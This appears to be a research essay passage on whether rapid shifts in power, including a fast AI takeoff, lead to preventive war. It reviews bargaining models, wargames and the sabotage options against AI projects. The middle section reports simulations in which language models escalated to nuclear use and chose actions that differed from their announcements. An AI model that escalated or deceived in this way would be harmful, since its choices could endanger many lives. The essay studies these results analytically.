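The evidence that a large advantage prevents war comes mostly from comparisons between pairs of states. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), the classic study, examined about 200,000 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year between 1816 and 1965. Fewer than one observation in 2,000 contained the start of a war. War was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly more powerful, which Bremer defined as having more than ten times the other's score on the capability index.

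The effect remained when Bremer allowed for other differences, but the absence of an overwhelmingly more powerful state ranked fifth among the six conditions that made war more likely. Sharing a border mattered most, followed by the lack of an alliance.

Daniel Geller's *Power Differentials and War in Rival Dyads* (1993) looked at disputes between long-standing rivals, which makes the comparison fairer because such states have something to fight about. War was roughly twice as likely when the two rivals were close to equal, or moving towards equality, as when one was well ahead or pulling further ahead. A breakthrough that starts from rough equality would widen the gap between the two states, so if the pattern held, the dangerous period would come before the shift or early in it.

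Håvard Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* (2008) argues that a large gap in power between two states may make war between them less likely, but that strong states get into more conflicts because they have wider interests and can fight further from home. A country that suddenly becomes much stronger widens the gap between itself and each rival, which should reduce the risk of war, but also increases its own capacity to fight, which should raise that risk.

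Lee's small sample does not support any simple rule. He treated two states as unequal if the weaker one's output was below 80% of the stronger one's. All six unequal pairs went to war, compared with four of the six pairs that were close to equal or in which one state overtook the other. But a state with an economy three-quarters the size of its rival's can still fight, and in 1941 Japan and Germany both thought they could beat an enemy with a larger economy. These cases therefore show only that a moderate advantage may fail to deter war.

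Even a ten-to-one advantage does not guarantee victory. The forum post *How David Beats Goliath* quotes an article that reports political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft's count of wars over two centuries in which one side was at least ten times as powerful. The stronger side won 71.5%. If the weaker state in the running example had the remaining 28.5% chance of winning a stake of 90, a war costing it 10 would be worth about 16 to it, so it could still credibly refuse a settlement that gave it less.

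That percentage probably overstates a typical weak state's chances, because weak states that expected to lose usually didn't fight. But governments are poor judges of their chances. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started wars won more than 70% of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. An advantage large enough to defeat a weaker state may therefore fail to deter it if its leaders overestimate their chances.

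### Why weak states refuse the demands of strong ones

A state with a large advantage may want more than safety from attack. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterring a rival, which means persuading it not to do something, from compelling it, which means persuading it to give something up or change what it is doing. Statistical support for preponderance mostly concerns the absence of war, and does not show that a strong state can compel its rivals.

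*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force if it refused. Sechser assembled them because the standard datasets did not separate these threats from attempts to deter. He left out cases in which the challenger had already seized what it wanted, because its threat was then meant to deter. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island, and once its flag was up, each needed the other only to do nothing.

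This distinction explains much of the appeal of a fait accompli, which lets a state deter its opponent when it would otherwise have had to compel it. Scholars generally think that deterring is easier, and Sechser reviews several reasons. A state trying to compel has to make the first move, which makes its threat less believable. Giving in to such a threat is humiliating and may invite further demands. People also resist losing what they have more strongly than they pursue gains.

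*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) builds on the last of these reasons to explain why weak states so often defy much stronger ones. In it, the target of a threat cares about its reputation. Suppose a strong state demands an island worth 5 to a weak one. If the weak state fought, it would lose 10 from the war and the island as well, for a total of 15. If it gave in and that settled the matter, it would lose only 5. But if giving in led to three more such demands, it would lose 20 in all, and fighting would be better if it discouraged the rest.

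The strong state can prevent this war by asking for less or by offering compensation. In the example, slightly more than 5 would be enough. Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much they need to offer. Their strength makes further demands more plausible, which gives a weaker state more to lose by giving in. But it also makes strong states worse at recognizing this, because they look at the balance of forces and see no reason for a weaker state to refuse.

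Finland's decision in 1939 fits this argument. The Soviet Union demanded a naval base and land near Leningrad, and offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked in November. In March 1940 Finland ceded about a tenth of its territory, more than the Soviet Union had originally demanded, but remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

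Greater power can also tempt a state to demand more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* points out that larger demands carry a greater risk of war. If a state's demands grow as fast as its advantage, the risk that a rival refuses them need not fall. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* cites recent American pressure on Iran, North Korea and China as an example. The United States was far stronger than Iran or North Korea, but neither had accepted its demands over nuclear weapons.

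These findings are compatible with Bremer's. Most weak states never receive a threat from a strong one, perhaps because they already do what it wants. Threatened states have usually ignored milder pressure, so they are probably more stubborn than average. The failure of many threats therefore shows that peace between unequal states is less secure once the stronger one starts demanding changes, not that power has no influence.

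### The dispute over nuclear superiority

Two studies published in 2013 reached opposite conclusions about whether a nuclear advantage helps a state get its way. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. It counted each side of each pair of opponents as one observation, for a total of 52. The state with more nuclear weapons achieved its basic goals in 54% of cases, compared with 15% for the state with fewer.

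Kroenig's explanation is that both sides in a nuclear crisis take steps that raise the risk of disaster, and the side willing to run the greater risk wins. A state with a larger arsenal would expect to suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war, because it could destroy more of its opponent's weapons before they were used. It can therefore accept more risk before backing down.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* used the dataset of compellent threats. About 20% of threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, compared with about 32% of threats by other states. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found that nuclear weapons gave the challenger no advantage. They argue that a threat works best if the challenger could take the disputed item by force or carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are a poor way to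 capture territory, and using them over a minor dispute would do the challenger enormous harm.

The two results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Kroenig compared larger and smaller arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compared having nuclear weapons with not having them. Kroenig also counted a state as successful if it protected what it already had, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if it changed something. Both sets of figures could be right if a larger arsenal helps a state keep what it has but doesn't help it take anything from others.

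Sechser and Fuhrmann have the larger sample and the cleaner test of whether nuclear weapons help states compel others. Kroenig's 52 observations are far from independent, because each confrontation appears once for each side and some crises include several pairs of states. The state with more nuclear weapons was often also stronger in other ways. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States had many more warheads and also had naval superiority in the Caribbean. It also made a secret concession.

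The dispute also provides little evidence about a state that could win a nuclear war without suffering retaliation. Nearly all the nuclear-armed states in the crises Kroenig studied had to fear that at least a few weapons would reach them. An advantage that removed this fear would be different in kind from having more warheads, and neither dataset contains a clear example of a state with such an advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent.

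Studies of deterrence give firmer evidence that military strength matters. Signorino and Tarar (2006) analysed states' attempts to deter attacks on other states they wanted to protect. Both the balance of forces and nuclear weapons affected the decisions to attack and to defend. But for many of the factors they examined, an increase could make successful deterrence more likely up to a point and less likely beyond it. A trend among moderately unequal states is therefore a poor guide to what an extreme advantage would do.

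### When the inequality is new

Most of the unequal pairs in these datasets had been unequal for a long time. The United States and Canada, for example, contribute many peaceful observations, each counted as evidence that preponderance keeps the peace. But the two countries had already settled most of what their difference in power could change before these observations began. A state that has just gained an enormous advantage over a former equal has not yet had time to reach such a settlement.

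In Powell's model in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), the risk of war depends less on whether power is equal than on whether the division of benefits matches the distribution of power. A strong state has nothing to gain by fighting for more if the weak state already holds little, but it has a reason to demand a new division if the weak state still holds what it had when it was strong.

For example, suppose a weaker state has a 20% chance of winning a war over territory worth 100. The war would cost the stronger state 10. It would cost the weaker state either 2 or 18, and the stronger state thinks both equally likely.

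If the inequality is long-standing, the weaker state might hold 20 and the stronger state 80. A war is worth 70 to the stronger state, so it has no reason to start one, and its rival can safely ignore any threat. If the inequality is recent, the weaker state may still hold 60. The stronger state then has 40 and could expect 70 from a war, so its threat is credible. It could keep 82 and leave the weaker state 18, which that state would accept whatever its costs of fighting. Or it could offer only 2, with an even chance of either keeping 98 or fighting a war worth 70. The stronger state makes the lower offer because it yields 84 on average.

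The balance of power and the uncertainty about the weaker state's costs are the same in both cases, but the risk of war is zero if the inequality is old and 50% if it is new. With less uncertainty, the stronger state would make the safer offer and avoid war, so a new inequality need not be dangerous. But it does lead the stronger state to make a demand that the weaker state might refuse, and Sechser's work suggests that strong states often misjudge such refusals.

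A better test would follow pairs of roughly equal states through the moment when one pulled far ahead, and record what each demanded over the next few months. Bremer's comparison cannot do this because it mixes the rare years in which a large inequality first appeared with thousands in which it continued. Geller's comes closer because it distinguishes rivals whose power was converging from those whose power was diverging, but those shifts took years and rarely left one side unable to resist.

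## Experiments and simulated crises

Sudden shifts in power are rare in history, but a researcher can simulate one in a laboratory, repeat it hundreds of times and change one feature while holding the others constant. The drawback is that the players risk a few dollars at most.

### A bargaining game with students

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, had students play Fearon's model of preventive war as a game for money, without describing it as a war. Two anonymous players divided $1 in each round. Player A, the rising side, offered a split, and player B, the declining side, accepted or rejected it. If B rejected it, each player lost 20 cents and a computer drew a winner, who took the whole dollar in that round and every later one. B had a 70% chance of winning the draw in the first round but only 30% from the second round onwards, and both players knew this from the start.

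The two treatments differed in how long a game was likely to last. After each round, the computer randomly ended or continued the game. In one treatment the chance of continuing was 70%, so games lasted 3.3 rounds on average. In the other it was 30%, for an average of 1.4 rounds.

With the longer future, rejecting the first offer is worth about $2.13 to B, while accepting is worth at most $1.56, even if A hands over the entire first dollar. With the shorter future, B has less to lose after the shift and should accept any first offer of about 73 cents or more. Theory therefore predicts that bargaining will always fail with the longer future and never with the shorter one.

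Each treatment had 36 students. Each student played 11 others in turn and then played a second series of 11 games.

| First-round offers | Series | Rejected with the longer future | Rejected with the shorter future |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 54% | 55% |
| All | Second | 63% | 51% |
| 70 cents or more | First | 43% | 24% |
| 70 cents or more | Second | 61% | 35% |

By the second series, bargaining failed more often with the longer future, as predicted, but the gap was far smaller than the theory implies. Across all offers it was 12 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was small partly because the A players offered too little. With the shorter future, they offered an average of 63 cents in the second series, when B had reason to hold out for 73.

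The effect is clearer among offers of at least 70 cents. Even there, some rejections with the shorter future made sense, because a B player gained about 3 cents on average by turning down exactly 70 cents. Tingley also mentions an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, based on a different model, in which a longer future again led to more conflict.

The students came closer to the predictions with practice. A government facing a rival's breakthrough will probably have had no practice, so the first series may be the better guide. Tingley suggests that leaders might learn faster because they have more experience of shifting power, and sees no reason why they would react to a longer future in the opposite way from students. That seems fair, but the rejection rates are weak evidence of how often states would fight, because a student who rejected an offer lost only 20 cents and put no lives at risk.

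In both treatments, power moved by 40 points in a single step that nobody could miss, and B had a turn beforehand. The treatments varied how much of the future came after the shift, not the shift's speed. A faster shift also leaves more years under the new balance of power, so the experiment gives some support to the first half of the curve calculated earlier, in which the risk of war rises as a slow shift speeds up. It cannot show whether the risk falls again once a shift is too fast for the declining state to respond.

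A small change to the game would test this. If the computer changed the odds before B's first decision, B would have only a 30% chance of winning the draw and, with the longer future, should accept any offer above 24 cents. Players might refuse such low offers, because people in bargaining experiments often turn down offers they find unfair, even when this costs them money. Tingley's tests concern offers made at the old odds, so they don't show whether players would accept these lower ones.

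Another version could tell B only the probability of a shift. If A offered the whole first dollar, B should reject it once that probability exceeded about 39%. This would test whether people attack on suspicion, as the models of secret arming predict.

### Simulated nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

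On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

In the power-transition scenarios, a rising state confronted a declining one. Payne reports that the players in every one of these games talked of acting before the balance shifted. There were at most six such games, because they were among the nine games (of 21) that had no deadline, and at least three of those nine used a different scenario.

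The players also read in the scenario text that their opportunity might not return. Claude, playing the rising state, gave this as a reason to act at once, writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Because Claude was repeating a warning from its instructions, its answer is little evidence that the situation itself makes waiting look dangerous.

The instruction also made the scenario a poor test of preventive war, because it gave the rising state a reason to hurry, while in the bargaining models that state gains by waiting. When Claude played the declining state, it wrote that it could not "afford to appear weak" in front of other powers. This worry about reputation is closer to Sechser's explanation of why weak states resist threats than to the fear of a worse settlement later. In another of Payne's quotations, the player wrote that it had limited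 time before its position deteriorated further, which fits the theory of preventive war better.

Payne also compared the nine games without a deadline with the 12 that had one. The difference was largest for GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline but in all eight with one. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak rose from 175 to 900. Claude's stayed at around 850.

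All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out nuclear war.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes on the 19th, just before the deadline. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, partly because it hadn't carried out its earlier threats. In Krainin's model, peace can similarly last until the decline is about to begin. A rising state could make the same mistake as Gemini if it takes its rival's patience for acceptance.

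However, the simulations with deadlines also used different scenarios, including a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a nuclear first strike. These higher stakes may explain part of the violence, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the deadlines.

A deadline also differs from a shift that is too fast to answer. The players knew when the deadline would arrive and could act on every turn before then, much like Israel before Iraq's reactor was due to start up. If the result applies to governments at all, it suggests that a deadline they can foresee is dangerous. It provides no evidence about a breakthrough that is complete before the rival notices.

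Another problem is that no model made a concession during the tournament, although eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind. Bargaining theory is about which settlements each side would accept, so a tournament without concessions cannot show whether a completed shift in power leads to peace. Governments do sometimes concede, as Khrushchev did over Cuba and Soviet leaders did over East Germany.

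The games also do not test whether an overwhelming advantage deters war. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had a nuclear advantage of 57% to 43%, which is far from overwhelming, and it lost all four that it played against other models.

It is unclear why the models used nuclear weapons so readily. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrains human leaders, or may have absorbed Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes AI models to escalate.

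Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is therefore a poor estimate of what governments would do. Even the direction of an effect may depend on the model. In a scenario about defending an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

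Language models might matter more as advisers to governments than as stand-ins for them. *AI as Strategist* (2026), an analysis by the research organisation RAND, describes a possible world in which AI agents exchange dozens of strategic moves a day. In its experiments, even models aware of the risks of escalation could slide towards conflict through a series of moves and countermoves.

Faster decisions would also weaken the argument that an extremely fast shift is safe. If AI cut a declining state's response time from six months to one, a shift would have to finish in under two months, instead of about 11 months, for that state to have no reason to attack.

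### A crisis exercise with human players

RAND has also run exercises in which people respond to a race for AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI. The crisis therefore involved both a possible decline and a possible rise in US power.

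All six runs used this scenario, so they cannot show what a shorter or longer timetable would have changed. The participants knew about the Chinese programme, although they could doubt that it would succeed, and twelve months' notice gave them plenty of time to gather evidence before acting. To test the effect of speed, RAND could give some groups a year's warning and others a month's, and tell the rest only after the Chinese system was complete.

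Even without such a comparison, the discussions showed that participants' beliefs about timing influenced their recommendations. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain an advantage over the others wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The options included countering China's progress and speeding up America's, even at some risk to stability between the two countries. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

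The earlier calculations treated response time as fixed, but these participants would have tried to shorten it. A rising state therefore cannot safely assume that a rival will respond as slowly as it has in the past.

Hurrying would also make mistakes more likely. Participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had AGI, and their estimates of the time remaining depended on what they thought AGI was. A government that skips its usual procedures has less time to settle such questions, so it is more likely to act against a programme that was never close to success.

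## Would a rival notice and respond to a fast AI advance in time?

RAND told the participants in its exercise about the Chinese programme at the start. A real government would have to discover such a programme, decide whether stopping it was worth the danger, and then act before its rival was too far ahead. If this took six months, as assumed earlier, the government would be too late to stop a shift that took less than about 11 months.

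Some writers expect governments to respond quickly enough to restrain each other. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Because they think such sabotage would be relatively easy, they believe the threat already constrains the leading AI powers.

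The threat can deter a state only if its rivals can notice the project and reach it in time. The outrunning argument, that a very fast shift is over before anyone can respond, assumes that rivals cannot do this.

### What a rival could see

The fastest scenarios involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one when AI starts to make the American developer's research ten times faster. By the time the Chinese developer reaches the same point, the American one has made progress that would previously have taken five years. The Chinese developer is still six months behind, but the gap between their systems is ten times larger.

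A gap like this might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead sufficient for complete world domination. Oscar Delaney of IAPS stresses that the size of the gap matters, and that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not be enough. He thinks too fast a takeoff could blindside China, while too slow a takeoff might never put the United States far enough ahead. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. But that range includes both four months and four years, and a rival that needs six months to respond would clearly have enough time only in the longer takeoff.

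Parts of an AI project are hard to hide. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out that a few companies produce most advanced AI chips and that large data centres are conspicuous and use a lot of energy. Governments can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. Finding out what the rival is doing with it is much harder, and a country can also run a data centre in another country. Counting chips also doesn't reveal a new algorithm that gets more out of them.

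Such algorithms seem to matter a great deal. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. California's frontier AI law covers only models above that threshold, so a foreign government that relied on it to detect advances would have missed most of these models. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A sudden build-up of chips would therefore remain a useful warning, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence that no fast advance was under way.

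Outsiders also cannot test systems that companies have not released. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had taken less than half an hour to work out where the numbers behind widely used American cryptography standards came from, a question that human searchers had failed to answer. Unless other governments had spies in the company, they learned what the model could do only when Anthropic announced it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the United States leads China by a matter of months, but such comparisons rely largely on models that outsiders can use. The gap between the best unreleased systems could be larger or smaller.

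Spies might well fill some of these gaps. Delaney doubts that American companies can keep China from following their technical work, and Brundage cites RAND's finding that the leading developers are years away from being able to reliably keep out sophisticated state hackers. China could also steal a copy of the model itself. That would narrow the American lead and give China less reason to attack, although China would get less out of the same model because it has fewer chips.

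China has its own reasons for secrecy. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a strategy in which China would conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, partly to prevent a premature clash with the United States. It also predicts that China will gather chips into clusters of perhaps 100,000 or more, which would be difficult to hide. American officials might then know that China was attempting something big, but not how close it was to success. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this kind of uncertainty leads states to attack on suspicion.

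### Whether leaders would believe it

A government can have the evidence and still misread it, as the CIA did with the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be working on other designs while the United States pulls away. He also thinks predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than following its development through espionage.

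Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that disbelief in superintelligence could make preventive war less likely. Superintelligence remains theoretical, so they expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But either might take that risk to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

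Disbelief would therefore restrain a government least when the shift was most dramatic. A government that had dismissed superintelligence would have had no reason to strike early. But if it changed its mind two months into a six-month takeoff, it would have to improvise, with no plans and no understanding with its rival about what either would tolerate.

Washington is no longer so dismissive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, American policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

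China's leaders seem less preoccupied with AGI. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. An American breakthrough is therefore more likely to surprise China than a Chinese one is to surprise the United States. American officials have worried about a sudden Chinese breakthrough for several years, and the earlier calculations suggest that this much foresight can cancel the protection against war that a fast shift provides.

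In 2024 Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a state can't race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great power conflict, but they allowed for exceptions. The state's rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, the state might keep its work secret, or its rivals might believe they could still win the race.

Katzke and Futerman set ignorance aside because their argument assumes that governments understand the stakes, and they think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. Kaplan's figures suggest that secrecy is somewhat more plausible, at least for algorithms. A rival in a close race could hold back because it hopes to win, but that hope would fade as the gap grew during a fast takeoff. The list omits a rival that understands the project, can see it and knows it is losing, but can't stop it before it finishes. If such cases are realistic,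 speed alone might prevent a war.

Even a government that recognized the danger might not know when to act. Delaney observes that AI development has no obvious red line, because AI takes over AI research gradually and a developer can add chips and enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. He argues that a vague threat can still deter, and that China could show its limits by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before escalating. But in a takeoff of a few months, each round of sabotage and negotiation would use up much of the remaining time, and leaders would be tempted to go straight to the more violent options.

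### Would a faster advance be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also thinks that a faster advance could be safer, but for a different reason. She argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. They will tend to assume the worst, and may strike for fear of facing a stronger opponent later. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

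A faster advance would shorten this period of ambiguity. Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would make crises easier to manage, for example by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade. She thinks most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other.

Her argument assumes that governments and rival companies can follow AI progress through published test results, computing power and other signs, but the outrunning argument is strongest when they can't follow it.

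| | Rival can follow the advance | Rival cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance takes many years | Time to negotiate, but also to attack | The danger that Kreps describes |
| Advance takes months | Safest for Kreps | Safest on the outrunning argument |

If a developer published its results, rivals would be less uncertain about its progress, but it would also warn them earlier. Secrecy would delay the warning, but it would leave rivals to guess at the developer's progress, and they might attack based on that guess.

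Visibility also addresses only part of the problem that bargaining theory describes. It helps if the danger comes from private information, because states that can observe each other's progress are less likely to misjudge it. But it does nothing about the commitment problem. If China could see the United States quickly pulling ahead, it would just learn sooner what it was about to lose. Kreps's argument is most convincing if the two countries advance at a similar pace, because each would then be reassured by what it saw of the other.

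She concedes that openness would be hard to maintain. A country that revealed its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival did not, and China might think secrecy gave it an edge. She suggests that countries reveal progress in small, verifiable steps, supported by tracking of computing power and energy use. Kaplan's account suggests that such tracking would miss much of what matters.

Kreps and Brundage also have very different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so an advance she would call faster could still take a decade. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress so far has been closer to his timetable. By October 2026, AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to the news site Decrypt.

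Brundage thinks this pace makes war more likely. He warns of a "preemptive war" (a preventive war in the terms used here), in which a state attacks because it believes its rival is close to an AI capability it could not tolerate, such as a way to neutralize the attacker's nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the superpowers took a long time to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction and to set up the contacts between their militaries that made it somewhat stable. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and a government that thought it was approaching a point of no return might strike on incomplete information.

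A fast advance would also leave less time for the agreements that Brundage thinks could prevent such a war. He wants common safety and security standards, with inspections to check compliance. But negotiators and scientists needed years to prepare earlier arms control agreements that relied on verification. He also says work on AI governance is progressing more slowly than AI.

Brundage's fear of a rush to strike assumes that leaders believe they are approaching a point of no return. He and a supporter of the outrunning argument could therefore agree about what would follow a breakthrough that nobody foresaw, but they disagree about how likely one is. By late 2026, so many governments and companies were talking about AGI that complete surprise seemed unlikely.

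Fearon, whose model of bargaining underlies much of this debate, contributed a chapter in which he finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilizing because they would increase the risk of panicked responses. He says this only in passing, and he is more concerned that unregulated access to AI would let people invent malicious uses for it. The RAND exercise gives his remark some support, because some participants wanted to bypass the usual procedures.

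### Whether a rival could act in time

Stopping an AI project could take less time than preparing for a war. Delaney lists what China might do, from least to most severe. It could launch cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, or hire American criminals to cut cables and damage grid connections. It could assassinate leading researchers. It could launch conventional missile strikes. Lastly, it could use nuclear weapons, either directly against AI infrastructure or high above the United States to destroy electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks the more severe options are much less likely.

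The milder measures could give the declining state time to prepare the harsher ones. Suppose a shift would take four months, and the declining state needs six months to prepare a missile strike but only one to carry out sabotage. Without interference, the shift is over before the missiles are ready. If sabotage at the end of the first month halts the shift for six months, the declining state's chance of winning stays at 50% until the end of the seventh. By then its missiles are ready, and a war is still worth 40 to it, compared with 28 for peace. To be safe from attack, the rising state therefore has to complete the shift before the declining state can carry out the quickest response that would seriously delay it.

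Delaney also estimates how likely sabotage is to restrain the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect the Communist Party to fall, or China to cease to be a great power, if only the United States develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

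Multiplying these figures gives about 25%, which is best understood as the chance that China causes a delay of at least six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney describes it as the chance that the threat and practice of sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, that chance is 42%, because it includes cases where the United States does not back down.

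| Outcome | Probability implied by Delaney's estimates |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects this, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, but the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

War seems most likely if China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down. The figures do not show how often China would notice the takeoff too late. It might also fail to delay American AI because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and because they are multiplied together, small changes matter. If each were ten percentage points lower, the total would fall from 25% to 15%.

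Stokes considers how the United States might respond if China were ahead. He wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading AI systems better. He also recommends an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an event in September 2026, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He writes in his report that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

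Preparations like these would probably shorten the American response time. Better tracking would give earlier warning, and officials who had already agreed on a threshold and chosen targets would have less to argue about once a crisis began. Germany's war plans gave it the same advantage in 1914. The faster the United States could respond, the less China would be protected by the speed of its advance.

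Other countries notice such preparations. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) reported Stokes's proposal eight days after its publication, under a headline calling it extremely reckless. Chinese officials who read it would have a reason to conceal or disperse their AI projects, and perhaps to draw up similar plans against American ones.

Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that an ordinary military can hit them. Attacking one in China or the United States would be far more dangerous because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Iranian attack is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would dare to strike a nuclear-armed rival.

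One way to reduce the temptation to attack is to make an attack less effective. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand one, drawing on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. In the earlier model of secret arming, a declining state whose attack would fail half the time needed twice as much suspicion to justify it. But Delaney warns that protecting data centres would be slow and expensive. A country that started moving them underground might also look as if it was preparing to race.

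Delaney suggests that anyone who wants mutual sabotage to keep the peace should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is going on. A government would have to be very confident in the theory to leave its most valuable technology exposed on purpose.

### Could power shift within months?

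AI progress in late 2026 was fast but showed little public sign of an explosion. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But according to The News International, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

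Both statements could be true. AI may have kept progress on its previous trend as further gains became harder to find, or its effect may have grown between the two statements. People outside the company can't easily tell which, and a foreign intelligence agency would have the same difficulty dating the start of an intelligence explosion.

Even steady progress can give a developer a sizeable advantage, though nowhere near a decisive one. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer three months ahead needs about 36% less computing power than its rival to get the same result. If AI made this progress ten times faster, three months would bring an 88-fold efficiency gain. Shifts in power completed within months therefore seem to depend on an acceleration that no developer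 had publicly reported by early December 2026.

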